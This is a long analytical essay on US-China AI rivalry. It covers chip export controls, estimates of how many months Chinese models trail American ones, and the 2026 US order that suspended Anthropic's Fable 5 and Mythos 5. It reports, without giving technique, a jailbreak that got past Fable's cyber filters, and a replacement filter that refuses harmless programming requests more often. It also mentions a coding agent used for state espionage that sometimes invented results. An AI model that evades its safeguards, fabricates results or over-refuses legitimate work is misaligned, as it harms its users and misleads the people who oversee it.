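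China's effort to build its own chip industry began before the US controls on AI chips. Beijing set up its chip fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan the next year. Huawei presented its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2018, before BIS blacklisted the company. In July 2022, three months before the first of the AI chip rules, the Canadian firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making chips with a 7-nanometre process.

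But American pressure began before October 2022. BIS blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and a 2020 rule cut it off from TSMC, which left Huawei with little choice but to work with SMIC. BIS blacklisted SMIC in December 2020, and SMIC reached 7 nanometres after that. These earlier restrictions may have sped up the programme even though they did not start it.

Chinese companies' purchases changed later, which fits the critics' account better. The state had been paying for chip factories for years while most AI companies kept buying from Nvidia. The controls seem to have given Huawei customers. Even so, Washington was not solely responsible for the 41% share in 2025. It blocked the H20 for about three months that year, and Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip for much of the rest of the year.

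The controls would have backfired in AI only if they led Chinese factories to add more computing power than China lost in imports. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and a few other newly restricted destinations had recently brought in 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had held a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 without the controls, it would have had the equivalent of about 4.4 million H100 chips instead of 1.9 million. That difference of 2.5 million is more than twice what Chinese factories could have contributed by then, even if every chip of unknown origin in China's stock were Chinese-made.

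The same assumption gives a rough figure for the delay. If the extra chips had come from all other countries in proportion to their holdings, the American advantage would have been about 3 to 1 instead of 8.5 to 1. With effective compute growing 30-fold a year, the lag would have been about four months instead of nearly eight, so the controls would have delayed China by three or four months. The true delay would be shorter if Chinese demand would have grown more slowly than the world's, and longer if it would have grown faster. The figure also covers only the period to the end of 2025. If the customers Huawei gained help it mass-produce good chips several years sooner, China could eventually gain more compute than it lost.

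## Tests of models: how many months separate the two countries

Chip counts and a formula gave a delay of roughly three or four months. Tests of finished models instead measure the actual gap between the two countries. In 2026, people who compared the same few Chinese and American models put that gap at anywhere from a couple of weeks to eight months.

### From a score to a date

A benchmark score has no unit of time. To turn a gap in scores into months, an evaluator finds the first American model that reached the Chinese model's score and counts the time between the two releases:

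lag = release date of the Chinese model − release date of the first American model with that score

The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this rule to the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60.

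The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. For its best-known evaluation, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A plain average of the nine scores would treat easy and hard tasks alike, and it could not compare models that had taken different tests. CAISI therefore used item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and picks the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks:

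probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports capability on a scale where a model solves a task half the time if its capability equals the task's difficulty, and each extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On tasks that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve about 76% and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

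V4 scored similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. DeepSeek released V4 eight and a half months later, on 24 April 2026, and CAISI estimates the lag at about eight months. V4's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, which is less than American models gained in a month at the pace of that period. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 is level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old when V4 was released.

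### Objections to the eight months

V4's lag comes mainly from three of the nine benchmarks. GPT-5.5 beat it by 33 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), by 34 on PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) and by 39 on CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges). On the other six, the gap was at most seven points.

ARC-AGI-2's test set is semi-private, and PortBench is wholly private. CAISI built PortBench itself and had not published a full description when it reported the result, so outsiders could not check whether the test was fair. But secrecy also keeps a test out of a model's training data. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. The hacking challenges are public, and V4 did worst of all on them, although CAISI tested it on only some and estimated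 the rest statistically.

The choice of comparison models also looks unfavourable to V4. CAISI's table of scores compares V4 with GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, and omits GPT-5, the model V4 supposedly equals. This makes the table hard to check but does not affect the lag, which CAISI derived from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The table also includes another American model, GPT-5.4 mini, to compare costs; V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

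CAISI's weighting matters more. It counts the five subjects equally, but in this evaluation abstract reasoning and cybersecurity had one benchmark each while mathematics had three. The three benchmarks on which V4 did badly therefore carry about half the total weight. If all nine benchmarks counted equally, those three would carry a third, and V4's lag would probably be shorter. There is no correct set of weights. Someone worried about cyberattacks would want even more weight on cybersecurity, while a school choosing a mathematics tutor would want very little.

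CAISI also belongs to the department that writes the chip controls. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" when CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests a political agenda and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis finds a fairly constant one. But CAISI's later results do not seem intended to belittle Chinese models. Three months after V4, it found a Chinese model only four months behind in cybersecurity.

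### The measurements since 2025

CAISI's 2025 evaluations reported scores but did not estimate a lag in months. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI (2025) then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model when it came out that November, and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56% of a set of real programming problems, while Anthropic's Opus 4, which was more than five months older, solved 67%, implying a lag of at least five months on that test. But Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test.

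In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* compared Zhipu's model with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capability and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cybersecurity. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was about six months in overall capability and four months in cybersecurity.

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For the months since January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country, and finds an average lag of four months. In an earlier edition, the average was three months. These lags aren't directly comparable with the Chinese average, since American companies such as Meta have also published leading open-weight models.

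Epoch's scores also show how much the lag depends on when it is measured. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 with a score that OpenAI's o3 had passed seven and a half months earlier. Eight weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached a level that GPT-5 had passed less than six months earlier. The lag grows by a day every day between big Chinese releases and then drops suddenly, so a study done just after a release will find China catching up.

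The margin of error can also be several months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro became the first American model to score higher. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which would place it anywhere from eight months behind to slightly ahead of every American model then on sale. The true uncertainty about the gap is smaller, because the ranges for recent American models also extend further above their scores than below, and the errors are probably correlated.

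*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares models only on cyber skills. It found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks but nearly seven on multi-step simulated attacks. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It probably underrates the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

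Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives the assessment most favourable to China. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that it calls the performance gap "effectively closed", based on benchmark percentages, and does not estimate the gap in months.

| Period or date | Evaluator | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 7 months behind on average, range 4 to 14 |
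| January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Open-weight models, cyber only | 6 to 10 months behind |
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek V3.1 | Behind, no figure in months |
| November 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind, over 5 months on programming |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | 4 months behind on average |
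| 2026 | Stanford's AI Index | Best models of both countries | Gap "effectively closed" |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months behind overall, 4 in cyber |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months behind |

The estimates of the lag show no clear trend. UK AISI's results suggest that China is catching up in cybersecurity, but its comparison covers only a few models. Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag has barely changed. The post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* plots noticeably different curves for the lag using Epoch's index and the Artificial Analysis index. In the Artificial Analysis curve, the lag suddenly collapses at the end.

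### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Axios declared the "commanding lead" gone in *China just erased America's AI lead*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

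They had some evidence for this. On Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* notes that no Chinese model had topped Arena's coding ranking before. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 outperformed Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 above GPT-5.5, which was 12 weeks old, so K3 lagged by less than three months on that index.

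The case was weaker than it looked. Arena measures what voters like, and a good-looking web page is weak evidence of how a model handles a long research task. Moonshot chose its own 35 benchmarks. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi adds that Moonshot ran them all at maximum effort, which usually takes far more computation per question than similar tests of Fable or Sol. He thought K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six.

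A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model is given each flaw, has to build an attack that exploits it, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

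An earlier CAISI report, on GLM-5.2, put GPT-5.5 at 41% on the same benchmark. The two reports give GLM-5.2 slightly different scores (21% and 24%), but the difference is too small to put K3 above GPT-5.5. So K3 was ahead of GPT-5.5 on a broad index, which implies a lag of less than 12 weeks, but behind it at writing exploits, which implies a lag of more than 12 weeks.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, the first Chinese model in the institutes' published results to do so. The two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten. If attempts are independent, ten tries with K3 have a 65% chance of at least one success, about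 the same as a single try with the best American model. The simulation has no defenders, but a real company would, and they might notice the failed attempts.

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and that K3's overall cyber score rests on one benchmark. The public versions of those American models would refuse much of this work, which K3's safeguards did not prevent. K3 may therefore have been more useful than a stronger American model to a criminal with no special access, so the comparison overstates the American lead in what an outsider can do. It is a better guide to what the two governments could do, since each could presumably get a version without the safeguards.

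### The comparisons of autumn 2026

By late November the American models had pulled ahead again. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, behind models from OpenAI, Google and Meta as well. The index had recently changed its method in ways that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models, such as adding a test of how often a model makes things up. The 18-point gap therefore can't be compared with June's nine-point gap.

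The same article cites an Epoch AI report that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and a September estimate by Mozilla that puts open-weight models three to six months behind. The article's own nine-month figure is a projection. Reuters has reported that Zhipu delayed its releases because it had lost access to chips, which would be an early sign that the November limits on rented chips are working.

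Among small models that people can run on their own machines, however, the United States was catching up with China. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B had been out for several months when an American company, Thinking Machines, released a model that equalled its score of 20.

In October the state newspaper China Daily reported that the gap had narrowed to around 3%, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a critic of Chinese models, named "near-frontier performance" as one reason American companies use them, although it attributed much of the progress to distillation. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic's fortune, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for work of much economic value.

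### Why the figures differ

The same two models can be described as 3% apart or eight months apart. On the six benchmarks where DeepSeek V4 did well, it averages 88% and GPT-5.5 averages 92%. On the three where it did badly, the averages are 41% and 76%. Anyone who tests only on the six will conclude that the countries are almost level. But most of these six are old tests on which strong models score close to the maximum, so they can no longer show which strong model is better.

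Developers also report results from tests that favor their models. DeepSeek's figures implied that V4 was two months behind, but CAISI found that it was eight months behind. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it about two months behind at most, but CAISI found a lag of six months. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on a public science test (91.4% against 90.9%) and far lower on the private PortBench (42% against 61%).

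The usual explanation, which may be right, is that Chinese developers train for the public tests. Their models may also be weaker at long tasks such as PortBench, in which the model has to plan and correct itself. UK AISI found the same weakness when it compared short tasks with long attacks. Under either explanation, Chinese models would do worse in real work than on public benchmarks, but the remedy would be different. A developer that has neglected long tasks can train for them, and K3's progress on the simulated attack suggests that Moonshot did.

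Release dates can also understate the lag. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. If the December version was already as good as the released one, DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 11 months behind it, not seven and a half. A lag counted from public releases also omits any time an American model spends in private use, as Mythos Preview did with Anthropic's partners. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, but a laboratory that is behind has more reason to release its models quickly.

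Some methods count the first model to reach a fixed benchmark score, so the result varies with the score chosen. In the discussion of *How far behind are open models?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro came out either five months behind or eight to nine, depending on the threshold. The post also warns of a "winner's-curse bias". The first model to reach a threshold has often been lucky, and if a benchmark's operators test more closed models than open ones, the closed models get more chances to be lucky.

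On CAISI's scale, a month of lead also means a larger gap in scores when progress is fast. If GPT-5 scored about 800, American scores rose by about 33 points a month between August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, then by about 100 a month until GPT-5.5 in April. These rates are rough because they rest on three models. An eight-month lag at the slower pace is a gap of about 265 points, while a four-month lag at the faster pace is a gap of 400. Thezvi's remark that "the months are denser now" makes the same point about K3.

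Most independent measurements from 2026 are consistent with a lag of four to eight months in general capability. The shorter estimates come mainly from public benchmarks and votes, and the longer ones from private tests and long tasks. Long tasks deserve more weight in judging whether a lead gives a veto, because most of the capabilities that worry governments involve them.

### What a gap implies about the chip controls

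A small gap between Chinese and American models does not show that the export controls failed, because China might have caught up or taken the lead with unlimited chips. K3's starting weights match Blackwell chips that Washington has refused to sell to China, so its success is at least as much evidence of leaks as it is evidence that chips matter little. Chinese models may also be close partly because their developers copy American ones, which chip controls were not designed to prevent.

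A large gap also does not show that the controls worked. France can buy Nvidia's best chips freely, yet the model that its leading developer, Mistral, released in May 2025 scored about 135 on Epoch's index, below the 139 that China's Alibaba had reached the week before. Mistral had less money and fewer engineers than Alibaba, and free access to chips did not make up for that. American laboratories could likewise owe much of their lead over China to having more money and engineers.

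Changes in the gap are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A model released this year depends on chips that its developer obtained over the previous year or two, and American spending on compute has risen enormously over the same period. If the gap widens in 2027, people will credit the November rule on rented chips, though part of the change may come from American data centres that were already under construction.

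Testers also run only one copy of a model, on whatever hardware they have. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 in the cloud on H200 and B200 chips, which Chinese companies struggle to get. Its eight-month figure therefore doesn't measure DeepSeek's capacity to serve V4 to hundreds of millions of people, which is where the controls may have hurt most.

Lags in months are also a limited test of a veto because they measure how long China took to match capabilities that it now has. A capability that China never matched would not appear as a long lag until years had passed. UK AISI says that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. One capability to watch is arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, which American models could achieve by July 2026 and K3 could not. If Chinese developers stay within the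 four to 14 months that Epoch has recorded since 2023, one of their models will achieve it between November 2026 and September 2027.

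## Withholding the models themselves

Chip controls affect the models a rival will build later. A government can also refuse access to existing models, as the US did in June 2026 with Anthropic's two most capable ones. Of all US measures since 2022, this came closest to directly testing a veto.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had filters that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to find and repair software flaws. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable's filters. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that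 Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to US officials.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use either model, and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

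On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It let a list of trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos without a licence, but left the controls on Fable in place. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

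### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something that did not require one before. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that often precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that BIS has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking tools, usually about particular customers, but it had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

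Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the two powers the letter cites. One lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second was an odd basis for the order, which also covered nationals of every friendly country.

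Export law mostly concerns transfers, but a Fable user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer while the model stays on the server. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Weights fit export law best because they are a file that one person can give to another. The January 2025 diffusion framework had controlled some of them for the first time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 25,000 of them would need nearly four months to reach that threshold. The framework exempted most exports by companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. It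 also claimed authority over some weights that foreign developers had trained on chips made with American technology.

Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the framework exempted model weights that anyone can download. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes this exemption as a weakness because a developer abroad could free its model from American control by publishing the weights. The rule therefore gave other countries a reason to adopt open-weight models.

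A control on weights would not have cut off Fable's users, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein thinks it would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some who might have been needed to fix the jailbreak. He also considers whether the models' answers could count as controlled technology, since the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter names the two models and mentions no particular answers.

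The claim that access is an export has the weakest support. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that these opinions are still on the BIS website. It also argues that Congress would not need the Remote Access Security Act if BIS could already control remote access.

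Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer, because a user can extract a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering, in which a programmer can, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version that a computer runs. The rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States covers source code but exempts the finished version, even though it can be reverse-engineered.

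Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the courts less reason to settle the question. The November rule on rented chips avoids that question by requiring a licence for the chip rather than the service. Commerce could therefore still take a model offline in a day by sending another letter, even if a court later overturned the new order.

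### What the order withheld, and from whom

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, defended the order on grounds of cyber risk. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyberweapon, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The risk he describes is serious. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model found, on its own, critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If Fable's filters failed, a foreign intelligence service could get that ability by buying a subscription.

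Anthropic says its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws as the jailbroken model, and that all eight other models it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If Anthropic is right, Washington withheld an ability that a Chinese company already offered. But both accounts come from parties to the dispute, and Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, written three days after the order, that nearly everything then known about the trigger was second-hand.

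Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. But two weeks after the order, OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

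The order changed little for China because Anthropic had already barred Chinese users and companies, so it could only have affected those who had got in anyway. Hoefer mentions a report, from a single source, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and that officials feared the group would copy the model. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company.

Most of those who lost access were therefore Americans and customers in friendly countries. Customers who used the models through the large cloud companies lost access at the same time. Washington could cut off a running model within hours, but it couldn't cut off selected foreigners without cutting off everyone, because Anthropic had no way to separate them. Eighteen days was far too short to show whether Chinese developers would have progressed more slowly without Fable.

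Had it lasted, the order could have held back American AI too, by locking some foreign-born engineers out of their own laboratories' models. Losing even a fifth of its researchers would noticeably affect a laboratory's work. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories as high as 70% and conclude that such a ban would lock out most of these engineers. That overstates the problem, because many of them are American citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

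### How Europe reacted

Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. His Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, said Europe could not remain an open market that depends on technology designed and controlled elsewhere, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*.

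French party leaders from the far left to the far right called for more independence. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* quotes the former prime minister Gabriel Attal calling Anthropic America's Strait of Hormuz. In Britain, Al Carns, who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. The model had been on sale for three days, so few people can have come to depend on it, and the alarm was mostly about what Washington might do next time.

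IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects the idea that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. It suggests that officials had a safety concern and used export law because no other tool was immediately available. That would explain why an order about a faulty filter applied to foreigners. But a European company would lose access whatever the motive.

### Did the order help Chinese suppliers?

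According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued in July that ad hoc controls on American models could help China. Customers who don't know what will trigger the next order have reason to look for suppliers that Washington cannot cut off. CEPA, another Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers are already looking for "less erratic" sources.

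Competitors saw an opportunity. Within days of the order, Zhipu published its GLM-5.2 model and marketed it as available without borders. Japan's Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence. The advertising may well have been a response to the order, but such a model takes months to develop, so Zhipu must have been preparing the release long before.

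There is little evidence that customers switched. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that most European businesses still put performance ahead of independence. In May the French defence company Thales had signed a partnership with Google for a "sovereign cloud" in Germany. If Washington had kept Fable offline for a year, more businesses might have changed their minds. The Peterson Institute's warning is more plausible for governments and new projects than for companies that already rely on American models.

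### Reviewing models before their release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a review of frontier models. Compliance Week, a trade publication, describes the review as voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Developers may give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models qualify for review. The order also calls for a classified test of cyber capability.

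The June letter made the voluntary system harder to refuse. Anthropic has promised to give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help with testing. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before its launch and told them which partners would get it first. OpenAI described this as a short-term step while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of who may buy their most advanced systems.

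Tech Policy Press calls the result a de facto licensing regime. The Council on Foreign Relations objects that, without a law, the government has to rely on export controls and blacklists for purposes they do not fit. Congress and regulators were still considering permanent limits on foreign access in July, according to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which promotes ties between the two countries.

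Thirty days is an eighth to a quarter of a four-to-eight-month lead, so a full review before release would noticeably delay Chinese laboratories that copy American models.

### Company bans and copied answers

The leading American companies bar Chinese users, but the nationality and ownership behind a single account are hard to check. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding agent for espionage against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group broke into only a few of its targets, and the model sometimes invented results that people then had to check. Nobody outside the company has verified the campaign's success.

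A competitor that wants to distil a model can get an account, just as a spy can. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese laboratory, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models. The White House has also accused Moonshot of distillation. Beijing rejects such accusations. Outsiders cannot easily judge them, because the evidence is in the companies' private logs and both Anthropic and OpenAI gain if Washington restricts their Chinese competitors.

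DeepSeek's own research gives a better idea of how much distillation can transfer. In its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, the company trained a smaller model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, in two ways. Trained by trial and error, the small model solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. Trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, it solved 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. Distillation therefore took the small model most of the way to R1's score, and DeepSeek found that it also needed less compute than trial and error.

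But the experiment also shows the limits of copying. The student remained weaker than the teacher, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and more training. The student had access to R1's full reasoning, whereas American companies usually hide much of their models' reasoning. The test covered mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so it is weaker evidence about long tasks such as breaking into a network.

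The alleged copying involved 16 million exchanges, 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small model, so a model could learn a great deal from them. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Copied answers can improve a model that a laboratory has already built, but they cannot replace the text and chips needed to build it.

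A laboratory can prevent distillation completely only by keeping a model to itself, and then it earns nothing from selling access. Releasing a model to a few known partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is a compromise. It gives a copier far fewer accounts to hide among, and it leaves most of the world without the model.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

A customer that an American company turns away can download a Chinese model instead of copying an American one. Developers can use many companies' models from one account through a service called OpenRouter. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026.

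These figures cover only part of the market. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily, and it does not count customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also measures the amount of text processed, so a cheap model doing bulk work counts for more than an expensive one doing something difficult. Graylin and Rosenwasser published the figures on 1 July, so most of the growth must have come before the June order and cannot be a reaction to it.

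Other evidence also suggests open-weight models are widely used. In July 2026 a group representing small American technology companies reported a survey of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. Nearly half of those that replied ran most of their live work on open-weight models, mainly through American hosting companies or on their own machines. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the city of Rio de Janeiro have all built models on Alibaba's Qwen.

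A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no supplier that can switch the model off, but it gives up some capability, especially in cybersecurity. It also needs the hardware: Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. At about $25,000 each, 64 H100s would cost $1.6 million. That is cheap for a government, though serving a whole civil service would take many more chips.

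Washington might also try to restrict the substitutes. In July, after reports that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, 179 founders and small companies protested, followed by a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. The coalition argued that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing the opposite case that week, according to an Axios report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Washington could stop American companies from hosting the models and perhaps persuade allies to do the same, but it could not recall copies that people already have.

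### Could Beijing withhold its own models?

Countries that rely on Chinese models depend on Beijing continuing to let developers publish them. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on the Peterson Institute, say this could change, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. China already requires developers to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering them to the public, and developers had done so for more than 700 models by the end of 2025. Officials could use that review to discourage a developer from publishing a model's weights, though there is no evidence yet that they intend to.

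Commercial reasons might lead Chinese companies to stop publishing their models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder's article that nobody should count on companies to keep giving models away. Publication suits a developer that is short of chips, because foreign customers then run the model on their own chips. A Chinese company with enough chips to run its model for customers worldwide might prefer to charge for access, as its American competitors do.

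Such a change would affect only later models. A country that had stored Kimi K3's weights could run it indefinitely, although the model would fall further behind the frontier each month. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of weights and the machines to run them, because a hosting service can close as suddenly as Fable did. They also recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries.

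### What other countries can build

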